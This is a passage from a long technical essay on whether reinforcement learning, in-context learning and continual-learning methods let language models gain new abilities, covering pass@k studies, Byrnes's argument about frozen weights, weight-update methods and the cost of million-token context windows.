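A model that gets a problem right only 1% of the time will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at one while it forgets how to do the other:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
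| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better by pass@1 but far worse by pass@256. Yue and colleagues found milder versions of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems when k was small, but their base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. In another of their training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

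With so many attempts, a model might get the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Of the 25 hardest problems the base model solved in a set of school-level questions, 24 had at least one attempt with sound reasoning. Luck is even less likely in programming, where a solution has to pass every test. They also found that, on two competition problems, the trained model's answers looked like ones the base model was already likely to write. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as then practised, selected among abilities the base model already had.

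By contrast, a model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on reasoning traces from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model at every k measured. This is good evidence that imitating long traces can add more than style, though such imitation needs a teacher that already has the ability.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute the inference from falling pass@256. If a model solves a problem in one of eight training attempts, its estimated chance of success is 1/8, and its estimated pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is less than 1 by about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but it still narrows the range of answers the model gives, which can make the model fail other problems it could solve before. Extending one run from 5 passes through the training problems to 20 barely changed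 pass@1 on two hard benchmarks (37.3% to 37.7%) but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Such losses could mask gains on new problems.

Chen and colleagues followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them during training, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it had solved before. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard benchmarks. Their version of the method can learn from such problems because it penalises every wrong answer, which leaves more probability for all other answers, including right ones.

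This shows that a falling average can conceal gains, but it is weaker evidence for new abilities. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has about a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so it may already have been able to solve some of the "unsolvable" problems occasionally. The method that Chen and colleagues built on this idea raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30. On two larger benchmarks, it did about as well as the base model. Their experiments used one training set and models with about 7 billion weights.

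Another possible explanation is the training that comes before reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on correct solutions and then rewarding its answers to the same questions improved pass@1 but not success over many attempts. Applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretraining checkpoint improved both pass@1 and pass@32. But Yue and colleagues also started directly from base models in mathematics, and their trained models still fell behind the base models at large k, so skipping the fine-tuning can't be enough by itself.

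Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 more clearly. They picked 10 problems that a student model solved only after dozens of attempts and 10 that it failed in all 256, had a teacher model write structured solutions, and fine-tuned the student on these before training it by reward. After three such rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning changed it by −0.5 points. The teacher supplied the new reasoning, and training by reward then made it reliable. This supports Yue and colleagues' claim about ordinary reinforcement learning, but also shows that a small amount of imitation can remove the limit they found.

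Even if reinforcement learning only selected among behaviors the base model already has, it would matter a lot for long tasks, because a small gain in reliability at each step lets a model complete a much longer chain of steps. Training can turn a long task that the base model would in principle complete once in a very large number of attempts into one that the model usually completes, which for most purposes is a new ability.

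### Learning to combine skills

The argument from short steps works only if a model can combine familiar steps in new orders. Researchers have tested whether models can learn this from reward, and the results at first seem to contradict each other.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model learned to apply functions such as f and g separately but never saw f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning taught it to combine them, and this skill carried over to new settings. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, where the task is to reach a target by doing arithmetic on given numbers. Models trained by reward could also handle more numbers than in training and arrange the operations in new patterns, though some patterns stayed difficult.

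In other experiments, practising skills one at a time rarely taught models to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised two mathematical skills separately and often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed problems that required both. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that rewarding single skills did little for tasks that switch between skills, while rewarding the combined tasks clearly helped.

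*Select and Improve* (2026) compares a model given examples that chain two small algebra problems together with a model given only the separate problems. Both were then rewarded for solving chains of three to five problems. The first model extended its skill to the longer chains, but the second did not improve at all, even though it could solve each problem separately.

Qu argues that the effect of reward depends on what the model can do beforehand. If it sometimes produces complete solutions, reward makes them common. If it can perform every part but almost never combines them correctly, reward works only when some complete solutions appear during training. If it can't perform one of the parts, it usually needs other training first. Qu tested this on artificial tasks with three small models. Some could perform every part reliably but didn't improve, because they never produced a complete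 solution to reward. With a modest number of examples of combining the parts, reinforcement learning produced large gains.

This seems the best account of the conflicting results, although experiments with small models and artificial tasks can't show that it holds for the largest systems. It also explains why long tasks are a problem. If a solution depends on ten choices in a row and the model makes each one correctly one time in ten, it will find the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts, so it will learn nothing from reward for the final answer. It will get a pair of those choices right once in a hundred attempts, which is often enough to learn from. Once the model is good at pairs, it may start to find groups of four.

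So the base model's limits aren't necessarily final, because each round of training starts from the model the last one produced. How far this can go is unknown. Someone has to supply tasks of suitable difficulty with answers a program can check, and a new concept may not divide into parts that can be rewarded separately, just as the woman with the dominoes earned no reward for noticing which squares were left over until she had completed the proof.

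### How high each kind of training can reach

In his dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski describes successive kinds of training as raising a ceiling:

| Training | Source of the training signal | Ceiling, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Mostly human writing | Whatever people can generate a lot of data for |
| Reward from human judgements | People comparing answers | People's ability to tell better answers from worse |
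| Reward for checkable answers | A program that grades answers | Higher, with no exact limit given |

Demski brought this up after conceding a point to Benson-Tilsen. He had argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped near human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that it would be no coincidence for a system that depends on human data. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had stated it, but he thought developers had already shown twice that they could change the method when the old one reached its limit.

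The second ceiling is higher than the first because people can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have produced. Demski expects models to fall short of it in practice because the part of the system that learns to judge answers copies human judgement only partly, and the people giving feedback often work quickly. When a program can check the answers, the model generates its own training data, and no person has to be able to solve the problem or judge the solution. Demski relies on some of the improvement carrying over to tasks a program can't grade, and thinks further methods might approach the deductive closure of human knowledge.

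Training may not get near his ceilings. Finding proofs lies below even the first ceiling, because human proofs exist in large numbers, but a model that has seen only finished proofs may still be bad at finding new ones. The ceilings also leave out a condition from the pass@k experiments, that the model must sometimes succeed before reward can help. A program can't easily supply the reward for research that takes months and has no answer key, so people have to judge it much as they judge each other's work.

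### Whether these systems are still imitators

People who call today's systems imitators have a reasonable case. R1-Zero's ability to reason started with predicting text, and Yue and colleagues found little in models trained by reward that wasn't already in the base model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reward changed what models output but left their internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. Qu cites experiments in which changing the mix of pretraining text changed which behaviour reinforcement learning amplified.

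The case against calling this imitation is that an imitator is trained to match a demonstrator, and R1-Zero's reinforcement learning had no demonstrator. Its reward did not depend on whether a person would have reasoned the same way, and its mixing of languages suggests that it did depart from the usual human style. Selection alone can also make a model unlike the people it learned from, because a model that always does what its demonstrators manage one time in a hundred is no longer a good imitation of any of them.

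"Imitator" therefore describes the source of much of the ability fairly well, but it doesn't cover everything the training rewards. No single label fits R1, because its developers trained it to predict human text, then on examples of readable reasoning, then by reward, and then on selected answers that a model had written.

After Byrnes published his essay on imitation and continual learning in March 2026, a reader objected that he discussed language models in general but argued as if they had only ever learned by imitation. Byrnes admitted that he had been a bit sloppy in moving between several beliefs. He thinks that imitation learning predominantly powers language models, but he hadn't argued for that in the essay, doesn't hold the view very strongly and hasn't defined "predominantly".

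He explained that the essay's main claim doesn't depend on how anyone describes training after the imitation stage. He also holds a broader version of the claim: neither imitation nor reinforcement learning on checkable answers can give a model with frozen weights the ability to keep learning as a person does over months of work.

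## Whether a frozen model can imitate a person who learns for days

Byrnes reaches this claim by asking what an imitator of a learning person would have to copy. In steps, his argument is:

1. A person who works on something for days changes as she works. Connections in her brain grow stronger or weaker, and her later thoughts depend on those changes.
2. A model with frozen weights can't change like this. What it picks up in use exists only as text in its window and as activations, the temporary values that the network computes from the text.
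3. To imitate her for days, the model would have to reproduce the effect of all her changes with temporary values alone.
4. The only practical way to find out where a large learning algorithm ends up after millions of steps is to carry out the steps and change real weights. Anyone who does that is running the learning algorithm, which is no longer imitation learning.

Hardly anyone disputes steps 1 and 2. Step 4 is more contentious because it would be false if a model could work out where a long course of learning leads without going through all of it. Byrnes supports this step mainly with thought experiments.

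### Byrnes's cases

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A deep Q-network can learn to play it starting from random weights. The network estimates how many points each possible move will eventually bring, and a training program keeps adjusting the weights to make the estimates more accurate. Byrnes imagines a transformer trained to predict the moves of such a network as it improves over a million iterations. The transformer's developers then freeze its weights and let it play.

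The transformer may well be able to play like the network at any stage it has seen, but Byrnes doubts that it can improve the way the network did. The network improved because a program repeatedly changed its weights, and the transformer would have to keep track of the effects of those changes while its own weights stayed fixed. He thinks more training data won't solve this, because it only brings the transformer closer to the best imitation that fixed weights allow, which may still be poor.

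Byrnes's human example is Joe, a typical person who spends a month learning introductory category theory. Byrnes thinks models can imitate Joe before and after the month but not the change in between, or at least not in a way that would carry over to someone who spends years building a field that isn't in the training data. The qualification matters because the training data includes category theory and many students' questions about it, so a model could imitate Joe plausibly on each day of the month without learning anything.

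Byrnes imagines putting a giant textbook on a whole new science, wildly different from anything in the training data, into a model's context window without changing the model's weights. He asks whether the model could understand the science, criticise it and build on it, and answers "absolutely not". This is his opinion, not an experimental result. Researchers could test something similar by training a model only on text from before a certain date and then giving it a textbook on a science that came later.

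Byrnes's last case is a future "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He imagines sealing the data centre off from the world for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual world for its inhabitants to explore. If they were real geniuses, they would have developed new sciences and new schools of philosophy by the time it was opened. Byrnes doesn't think longer context windows would be enough for language models to do this, though he allows that future models might reproduce what sealed-off human geniuses could do in one minute.

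The sealed data centre is a harder test than the textbook, so a model might pass the textbook test and still fail this one. A textbook presents the concepts in a sensible order, with explanations by someone who already understands them, whereas the geniuses in the data centre have to invent the concepts themselves.

If the limit appears only over long periods, ordinary comparisons of models with people can miss it, as one writer argued on an online forum in 2025. People often rank models by level of schooling, from primary school to university, but even a hard exam question takes a person only a short time. The writer preferred to ask what a clever person can do in five minutes, an hour, a day, and so on. People make mistakes in long chains of strict reasoning, yet they manage work that rests on hundreds or thousands of steps because they pack finished steps into concepts and then reason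 with those. One reader added that people had built up these layers of concepts themselves and then given them to language models ready-made.

The author expected progress along this scale to be slow and thought AI at the level of human researchers was probably more than ten years away. Another reader replied that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every four to six months, and METR has since measured growth at least that fast. The post is therefore a good argument for testing models on long tasks, but it isn't evidence that models will keep failing at them.

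### The cost of simulating a learner

The universality theorems imply that a transformer with frozen weights and a long enough context window could carry out a deep Q-network's whole training in its chain of thought. Byrnes's objection therefore has to be about how much computation this would take, which we can estimate.

Take a network with one million weights, which is small by today's standards. Suppose the transformer writes one token per weight and writes out all the weights again after every update. Over a million updates, it has to write

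10⁶ weights × 10⁶ updates = 10¹² tokens

At 100 tokens per second, this would take about 317 years. The context window would also have to hold at least a million tokens, because the model has to copy each weight forward before it drops out of the window. These estimates cover only writing down the results, and the arithmetic behind each update would need many more tokens.

Running the training program directly takes far less computation than simulating it. As a rule of thumb, a network does about two arithmetic operations per weight to process an example and about six to learn from one. A language model that uses 100 billion weights for each token would need about 2 × 10²³ operations to write 10¹² tokens. Training the small network directly, with one example per update, would take about 6 × 10¹² operations, so the simulation would need more than 30 billion times as many.

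Byrnes says his argument doesn't change if the transformer gets 10,000 passes with chain-of-thought reasoning instead of one. In this example, 10,000 tokens would be enough to write out one per cent of the weights once.

An agent that can run code doesn't need to simulate the network in text, because it can write and run a training program. But then only the small network learns, not the language model. The model could use the network to find good moves in Breakout, as a chess player can use a chess engine, without understanding the game any better.

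The model might also find a shorter route to the same result. A person can explain what she learned this week without describing her brain cells. If a few thousand tokens can hold the useful part of what a learner acquires, or if a model can infer it from a few examples, the figure of 10¹² tokens is irrelevant. How often such shortcuts exist is an empirical question that experiments on in-context learning partly answer.

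### Weight updates without changing weights

Suppose the window contains two examples of an unknown rule. An input of 1 gives 2, and an input of 2 gives 4. The model has to predict the output for 3. A simple learner might assume that the output is w times the input, start with w = 0, and improve w by gradient descent on the squared error. One step changes w by

Δw = −(η/N) × Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and output of example i, N is the number of examples, and η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.2, the change is 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. The learner now predicts 3, although the right answer is 6. Further steps bring w to 1.5, then 1.75, and so on towards 2.

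Attention can arrive at the same prediction without a w to change. It compares the new input with the input of each example by multiplying them, then uses the products to weight the examples' outputs:

0.1 × (3 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 × 4) = 3

This is exactly what the learner predicts after its first step.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, prove that one layer of a simplified kind of attention can carry out a step of gradient descent for any linear rule. To check whether training finds this solution, they trained small networks on a stream of problems, each with a new random rule and ten examples. A single trained layer behaved almost exactly like one step of gradient descent, and networks with several layers matched several steps. Deeper networks could also do better than plain gradient descent, because they learned to correct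 for the shape of the problem.

Byrnes cites this result when he grants that a model might imitate a minute of learning. If each step takes one layer, a model with 100 layers can take about 100 steps per pass, and it must write a token to send a result from its last layer back to its first. A million updates would require far more steps. However, the number of steps is a poor measure of how much a system can learn, because a better method needs fewer steps. In the example, a standard formula finds the best w directly, while gradient descent only approaches it.

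Linear rules are also much simpler than anything Joe has to learn in a month. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only a limited part of how in-context learning works in full transformers.

### Copying a learning algorithm

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tested something very close to Byrnes's thought experiment. They ran a reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many small tasks and saved each history, from the first random moves to skilled play. Then they trained a transformer to predict every action from the history before it, using the log-loss. They froze the transformer and gave it new tasks, where it had to fill its context window with its own attempts.

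In one task, Dark Room, an agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid. It knows its position but can't see the goal, and it receives a reward only when it stands on the goal square. An episode lasts 20 steps, after which the agent returns to the centre. In a harder task, with episodes of 50 steps, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. A third task uses images from a three-dimensional maze.

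The frozen transformer improved from episode to episode in all of them. On the key-and-door task it came close to the best possible performance, although it had trained on fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations of key and door. It also did well on a gambling task where the good options were nearly all odd-numbered in training and nearly all even-numbered in the test.

Two further results explain why it worked. Laskin and colleagues trained a second transformer only on recordings of agents that had finished learning, and in most tasks it didn't improve at all. Those agents already knew where to go, so the recordings never showed how to search. Published proofs have the same gap when mathematicians delete their failed attempts. The context window also had to be long enough to show progress. The first signs of learning appeared when it held about one episode, and near-optimal learning needed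 two to four.

The transformer also learned faster than the algorithm it had copied. In one test, the researchers kept only every tenth episode of each history, so performance rose more from one episode to the next, and the transformer then improved in bigger jumps too. This is evidence against the broadest reading of step 4, because the transformer reached a similar result without carrying out all the updates of the original algorithm. The original did end up slightly better after enough training.

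Byrnes mentions this work in his essay but hesitates to take it at face value. There is good reason for caution, because the transformer had little to find out. Locating a goal on one of 81 squares takes log₂ 81 ≈ 6.3 bits of information, and locating both a key and a door takes 12.7 bits. Everything else, including how to move and how to search, was already in the weights after training on up to 2,000 histories from the same kind of room. In Byrnes's terms, the transformer acquired information about its situation, whereas a Q-network that starts from random weights has to learn everything about the game.

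Variety in the training tasks also mattered. When Laskin and colleagues trained the transformer on 18 or fewer of the key-and-door combinations, it did not learn new ones in context. It began to with 37, and the best models had trained on more than 1,200. Something similar might work for human learning if developers had thousands of complete records of people learning different subjects over months. Such records hardly exist, and each would be far longer than four episodes of 50 steps. Laskin and colleagues name long episodes as the main limitation of their method.

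The experiment shows that imitation can produce a frozen model that learns by trial and error, but not whether such a model can learn anything outside the families of tasks it was trained on.

### Amodei's case for a longer window

Amodei is more optimistic about what fits into a window. In the 2026 podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him when a model could learn on the job the way Patel's video editors do, who spend months working out what he and his audience like. Patel said models did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, but he had no lasting way to help them improve.

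Amodei answered that training already gives models much broader knowledge than any person has, and that they can also learn in context. He described in-context learning as similar to human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". He said a window of a million tokens can hold what would be days of human learning, and that broad knowledge and in-context learning together "may just be enough" for his country of geniuses. He wasn't sure of this, but expected them to get a large part of the way there.

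Amodei's estimate of days is about right for reading time. A million tokens are roughly 750,000 English words, which a person reading 250 words a minute would finish in 50 hours, or about six working days. Six months of full-time work is around 1,000 hours, and reading for that long would require a window of 20 million tokens. Amodei regards longer windows as an engineering problem, because developers have to train on longer texts and find enough memory to run the model, but he sees no obstacle in principle.

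Amodei's main example was programming. A new employee may need six months to learn a large codebase, but a model can read the code into its context window and start work. Patel objected that programming is unusual because so much of what a worker needs to know is already written down in the code, whereas a video editor's sense of what an audience enjoys mostly isn't written down. Amodei answered that a model could look at earlier episodes, the history of edits and people's reactions online, and ask Patel and his staff questions.

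This would be enough for many jobs in which the worker mainly lacks information. Byrnes complains that people who propose longer windows think only about such jobs. He says no window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5, and no set of notes could let a 15-year-old do the work of the 35-year-old expert she might become. GPT-2 is a good example because it would fail to understand a modern textbook even if the whole book fit in its window. A current model is a less clear case because it starts with far more concepts, so it is more likely to be able to understand a new subject using what it already knows.

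Amodei and Byrnes are also predicting different things. Amodei was talking mostly about work that companies would pay for, in a world where people keep producing new knowledge and developers keep releasing new models. Byrnes's sealed data centre has neither. Models with long windows could be worth trillions of dollars, as Amodei expects, and still fail Byrnes's test.

Amodei's argument relied only partly on the context window. He said Anthropic was also working on models that learn continually, and he saw a good chance of solving the problem within a year or two.

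### Changing the weights in use

If frozen weights are the problem, developers could keep training the model. The main worry is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on something new damages what a network could do before. Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned a task whose inputs are always (1, 0), so only w₁ affects the output. If a new task's inputs are always (0, 1), training changes only w₂ and doesn't affect the old task. If the new inputs are always (1, 1), training also changes w₁, and the network gets worse at the old task.

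Forgetting is less of a problem in large models than researchers once expected. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an overview of the field, explains that larger networks forget less, partly because the changes needed for different tasks overlap less. Networks with broad initial training also forget less than those that start from random weights. An ability that seems lost is often still present in the network, so retraining the last layers recovers much of it. Developers already train language models in several very different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before.

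The simplest way to update a model is *periodic fine-tuning* on its own work. The model works for a day, a program selects the sessions that went well, and a training run adjusts the weights to make similar work more likely. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has used reinforcement learning on user data to update its model as often as every five hours.

The hard part is deciding what the model should learn from a session. If a program passed its tests, training can reward everything that led to it, but if a week's research failed, no one may know which decision was responsible. Training on everything in the session can remove abilities as easily as add them. Giving each customer separate weights would also cost companies more than running one set for everyone, and a customer may not want a shared model to learn from private data.

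Even so, some people who used to doubt that models could learn on the job now expect this approach to work. One researcher replied to Byrnes that in-context learning alone probably wouldn't be enough, but that relying on that view had made his predictions worse. He now leans slightly towards thinking that occasional fine-tuning, or training a model on the results of its own reasoning, will be enough.

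*Test-time training* updates the weights while the model reads. After each stretch of text, the program adjusts some of the weights to reduce the model's log-loss on that stretch. A passage has therefore already changed the weights by the time it drops out of the window. In some versions, the initial training chooses starting weights from which a few small adjustments help as much as possible.

The adjustable weights are limited in number, so new text gradually overwrites the traces of old text. Some methods try to slow this down, such as sparse memory fine-tuning, which changes only the small part of a network's memory that responds most strongly to the new material.

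Existing designs of this kind, such as Titans and Hope, are mainly ways of modelling very long texts. One forum contributor suspects that they could already learn crudely from experience, but that nobody has trained them on suitable data. Books and PDFs rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and doing better. Laskin and colleagues' results also suggest that the training data matters, since their transformer learned to improve only from histories that contained improvement.

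### Turning a document into weights

*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes a faster kind of update. It builds on *context distillation*, which takes the answers that a model gives with a document in its window and trains the model to give the same answers without the document. Normally this needs a separate training run for every document. In Doc-to-LoRA, a second network, called a hypernetwork, produces the change in the weights directly:

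θ_c = θ + H(c)

Here θ stands for the original weights, which stay frozen, c is the document, and H(c) is the change that the hypernetwork computes. The hypernetwork is trained on a large and varied collection of documents, each with questions and answers. It can then process a new document in a single pass, and the updated model can answer questions that nobody had thought of when the document was processed.

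The change is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has almost 17 million entries. Instead of changing each entry independently, a LoRA adds the product of two thin tables, for example one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096. Together these have about 65,000 entries, or 0.4% as many.

*Internalizer* (2026) applies the same idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights, about twenty times as many as the models in earlier work of this kind. The researchers tested whether the model could reproduce documents of up to 4,096 tokens that the hypernetwork had not seen in training, with nothing in the window to copy from. The model's top prediction for the next token was correct 84.9% of the time, and the correct token was among its top five predictions 97.8% of the time.

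These figures are less impressive than they sound. The original model already got about 63% of tokens right without access to the document, because much of any text is predictable. The test also gave the model the correct preceding tokens at every position, so its mistakes couldn't build up. If errors were independent, it would get 20 tokens in a row right only about 4% of the time. Reciting a document also doesn't show that the model can use it, and the researchers say their next step is to train and test on real tasks.

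This approach largely avoids catastrophic forgetting, because removing the LoRA restores the original model. But learning doesn't accumulate by itself. An agent that read several documents a day would have hundreds of LoRAs after a few months. It could load only the relevant ones, which is similar to looking up notes. Alternatively, its developers could merge them into the weights, but that would bring back the risk of interference.

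Another limit of context distillation is that it trains a model to answer as it would with the document in its window. If the model misunderstands Byrnes's textbook when it can see every page, a perfect distillation will store the same misunderstanding in the weights. Learning one chapter at a time might avoid this, if having the first chapter in its weights helped the model understand the second better than having the first chapter in its window. The model would then be starting to build new concepts on ones it had already learned. Testing for this would be much more informative than testing whether a model can recite text.

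When a reader cited Doc-to-LoRA as a sign of progress, Byrnes called such ideas "cool" but said they fell short of what he means by real continual learning.

### Whether updated models are still imitators

Byrnes says that if a system that keeps updating its weights did learn as people do, that ability would come from the code that gathers data and runs gradient descent in a loop, not from imitation learning. He leaves open whether such a system could work.

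This description seems fair for periodic fine-tuning. A model that trains on its own best sessions is imitating itself, and the improvement comes from whatever process selects those sessions. Test-time training is closer to imitation, since the model learns to predict the text it is reading with the same log-loss as in its initial training. But when that text is the model's own working notes, there is no human demonstrator.

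Doc-to-LoRA fits Byrnes's argument less well. Its hypernetwork learns to predict how training would change a model's weights, then makes that change without the training. Step 4 treats imitating a learning process as impractical, but Doc-to-LoRA does this in a small way. So far, it works for short documents but not for anything like a month of study.

The researcher who replied to Byrnes argued that imitation and learning in use can be combined. Training a model to imitate a person could shape how it updates its own weights as it works, so that it learns by imitation how to run a learning algorithm. Byrnes agreed that this is possible in principle if the designers start from a family of learning algorithms that includes the one they want to copy, so that imitation only has to find the right one. But he pointed out that even ambitious searches of this kind have covered only about 100 bits'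 worth of possibilities, which is tiny compared with the code of a real learning algorithm. Nobody knows how to write down a family that includes human learning.

So Byrnes is probably right that imitation with frozen weights can't reproduce months of human learning in an unfamiliar field. But this limit applies only while the weights stay frozen, and developers can change them once they find a good way to do it.

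The most important gap is in learning that builds on earlier learning. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, and the new concept may improve her understanding of the earlier ones. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, this is where language models are weakest. They can often learn a new task in context, but no method reliably carries what they learned over to later tasks. The overview suggests that combining notes, retrieval and distillation might be enough, or that models may need kinds of memory that work together over every timescale from seconds to years. It also expresses doubt that a model has to learn like a mathematician to contribute something new to mathematics.

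## What a long window costs and how well models use it

While a model's weights stay frozen, whatever it learns during a task has to fit into its context window. Leading models' windows have grown from about 2,000 tokens in 2020 to about a million. But long windows take a lot of computation and memory, and models tend to use long inputs less well than short ones.

### Comparing every pair of tokens

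Length is expensive mainly because of attention. In *full attention*, the network compares each token with itself and with every token before it, so an input of n tokens requires

n(n + 1)/2

comparisons. This comes to about 500,000 for a thousand tokens and about 500 billion for a million. Doubling the length of an input roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, and the network repeats them in every layer.

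The rest of the network does the same amount of work for each token regardless of position, so attention adds little to the computation for short inputs. We can estimate when it starts to matter for Llama 3.1 70B, an older model whose weights and design Meta published in 2024. By the rule of thumb of two operations per weight, each token takes about 140 billion operations, excluding attention. Given the size of the model's layers, attention adds about 2.6 million operations for every earlier token, so it matches the rest of the network at around 53,000 tokens. Llama 3.1's window ends at about 128,000 tokens, but if it could take in a million, attention would need nearly 19 times as many operations as the rest of the network for the last token.

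### What the model has to keep in memory

To write its next token, the model needs information about all the earlier ones. Computing this again each time would be wasteful, so the software stores it in a *key-value cache*. In every layer, each token has keys, which attention uses to judge how relevant the token is, and values, which hold the information that attention passes on. The cache takes up

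2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for keys and values. A layer keeps several separate sets of them, called heads, and the head size is how many numbers there are in a single key or value. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and it normally uses 2 bytes per number. For a million tokens, its cache would take up

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 1,000,000 ≈ 328 billion bytes

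or 328 gigabytes. The tokens themselves can carry at most about 2 megabytes of information, so the cache would be more than 150,000 times as large. It would also be more than twice as large as the model's weights, which take up 140 gigabytes. All users can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs a cache for its own text. A single conversation of a million tokens would fill the memory of more than four Nvidia H100s, AI processors with 80 gigabytes each. The processors also have to read through the whole cache for every new token, which slows the model down.

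Prices reflect some of this cost. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's page on the model it released in September 2026, lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, or $1 per million cached tokens. Both prices double if the prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. Reusing 900,000 cached tokens would therefore cost an agent $1.80 per step, or $180 over 100 steps. But prices are only a rough guide to costs. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a blog post that compiles figures from the makers' pages, Anthropic charges the same rate across the whole window of Claude Fable 5.2.

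### Training on long inputs

Even with enough memory, a model has to learn to use distant text. Attention depends partly on a signal for how far apart two tokens are. If the training texts are at most 32,000 tokens long, they never produce the signal for a distance of 60,000. Developers can rescale the signal so that longer distances resemble those in training, but this doesn't always work well.

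In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models, including two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 30 billion weights, on inputs of different lengths. They extended the original version's window by rescaling, as its developers recommend. Its average score on tests of finding facts in the input fell from 98.3% at 8,000 tokens to 63.1% at 64,000. The later version, built by Alibaba for longer inputs, still scored 98.2% at 64,000. The two versions also differed in other ways, so longer training texts may not explain the whole gain.

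Few texts are suitable for training a model to use a long window. Even *War and Peace* is shorter than a million tokens. Developers can fill a window by joining unrelated documents, but then the distant text doesn't help predict the next token, and the model learns to ignore it. Real long documents have a milder form of the same problem. *Big Bird* (Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) points out that much of the information about a token comes from its neighbours. The most useful texts are those in which a token depends on something hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier. A large codebase can contain such dependencies, and so could a full record of months of work, though such records are rare.

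Test designers face the same shortage. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to write conversations of up to a million tokens for testing memory. They acknowledge that this may favour models similar to those that wrote the conversations.

### Window sizes since 2020

In 2020, Zaheer and colleagues estimated that full attention could handle about 512 tokens on commonly available hardware. OpenAI's GPT-3, released that year, had a window of 2,048 tokens. GPT-4 offered up to 32,768 in 2023, and Google announced a window of a million tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024. So the largest windows grew almost 500-fold in under four years.

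Since then, most leading models have settled at around a million tokens. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. TecAdmin gives a million for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* cites Google's documentation for the same figure for Gemini 4 Neon, input and output combined. Even Muse Ember, Meta's smallest model, has a million-token window, according to a company post quoted in ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026). It costs only $0.10 per million input tokens. Million-token windows are evidently no longer limited to expensive models, but companies have not been competing to go far beyond that size.

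### How much human time fits into a window

A person who talks for eight hours at 150 words a minute says 72,000 words, or about 96,000 tokens, so a million tokens can hold about ten such days. A working year of 250 days would need about 24 million tokens. Full attention over that many tokens would require 576 times as many comparisons as over a million, and a cache like Llama 3.1's would take up almost 8 terabytes.

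This conversion can give too high or too low a figure. Few people talk for eight hours a day, and much of what they say at work isn't worth keeping. But people see and hear things that nobody puts into words, such as a customer's expression when she hears the price. They also leave much of their thinking unspoken.

Models also fill their windows much faster than a person would. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi-K2.5 can write 96,000 tokens on a single competition mathematics problem, as much as our speaker says in a day. It also reports that a coding agent based on a Qwen model used an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per programming problem, or about 52,000 tokens per turn. Such totals often count the same text again each time the model processes it. If this one does, the agent may have needed a window of much less than a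 million tokens.

After a year in a job, a person can repeat very little of what her colleagues said, but she has become better at the work. A window of 24 million tokens could hold every word they said, but the model would still have to develop something like her skill from those words.

### Finding facts in a long input

The simplest test of a long window is called "needle in a haystack". A researcher puts one out-of-place sentence in a long text and asks the model about it. The researcher varies the length of the text and the position of the sentence to see where the model starts to miss it.

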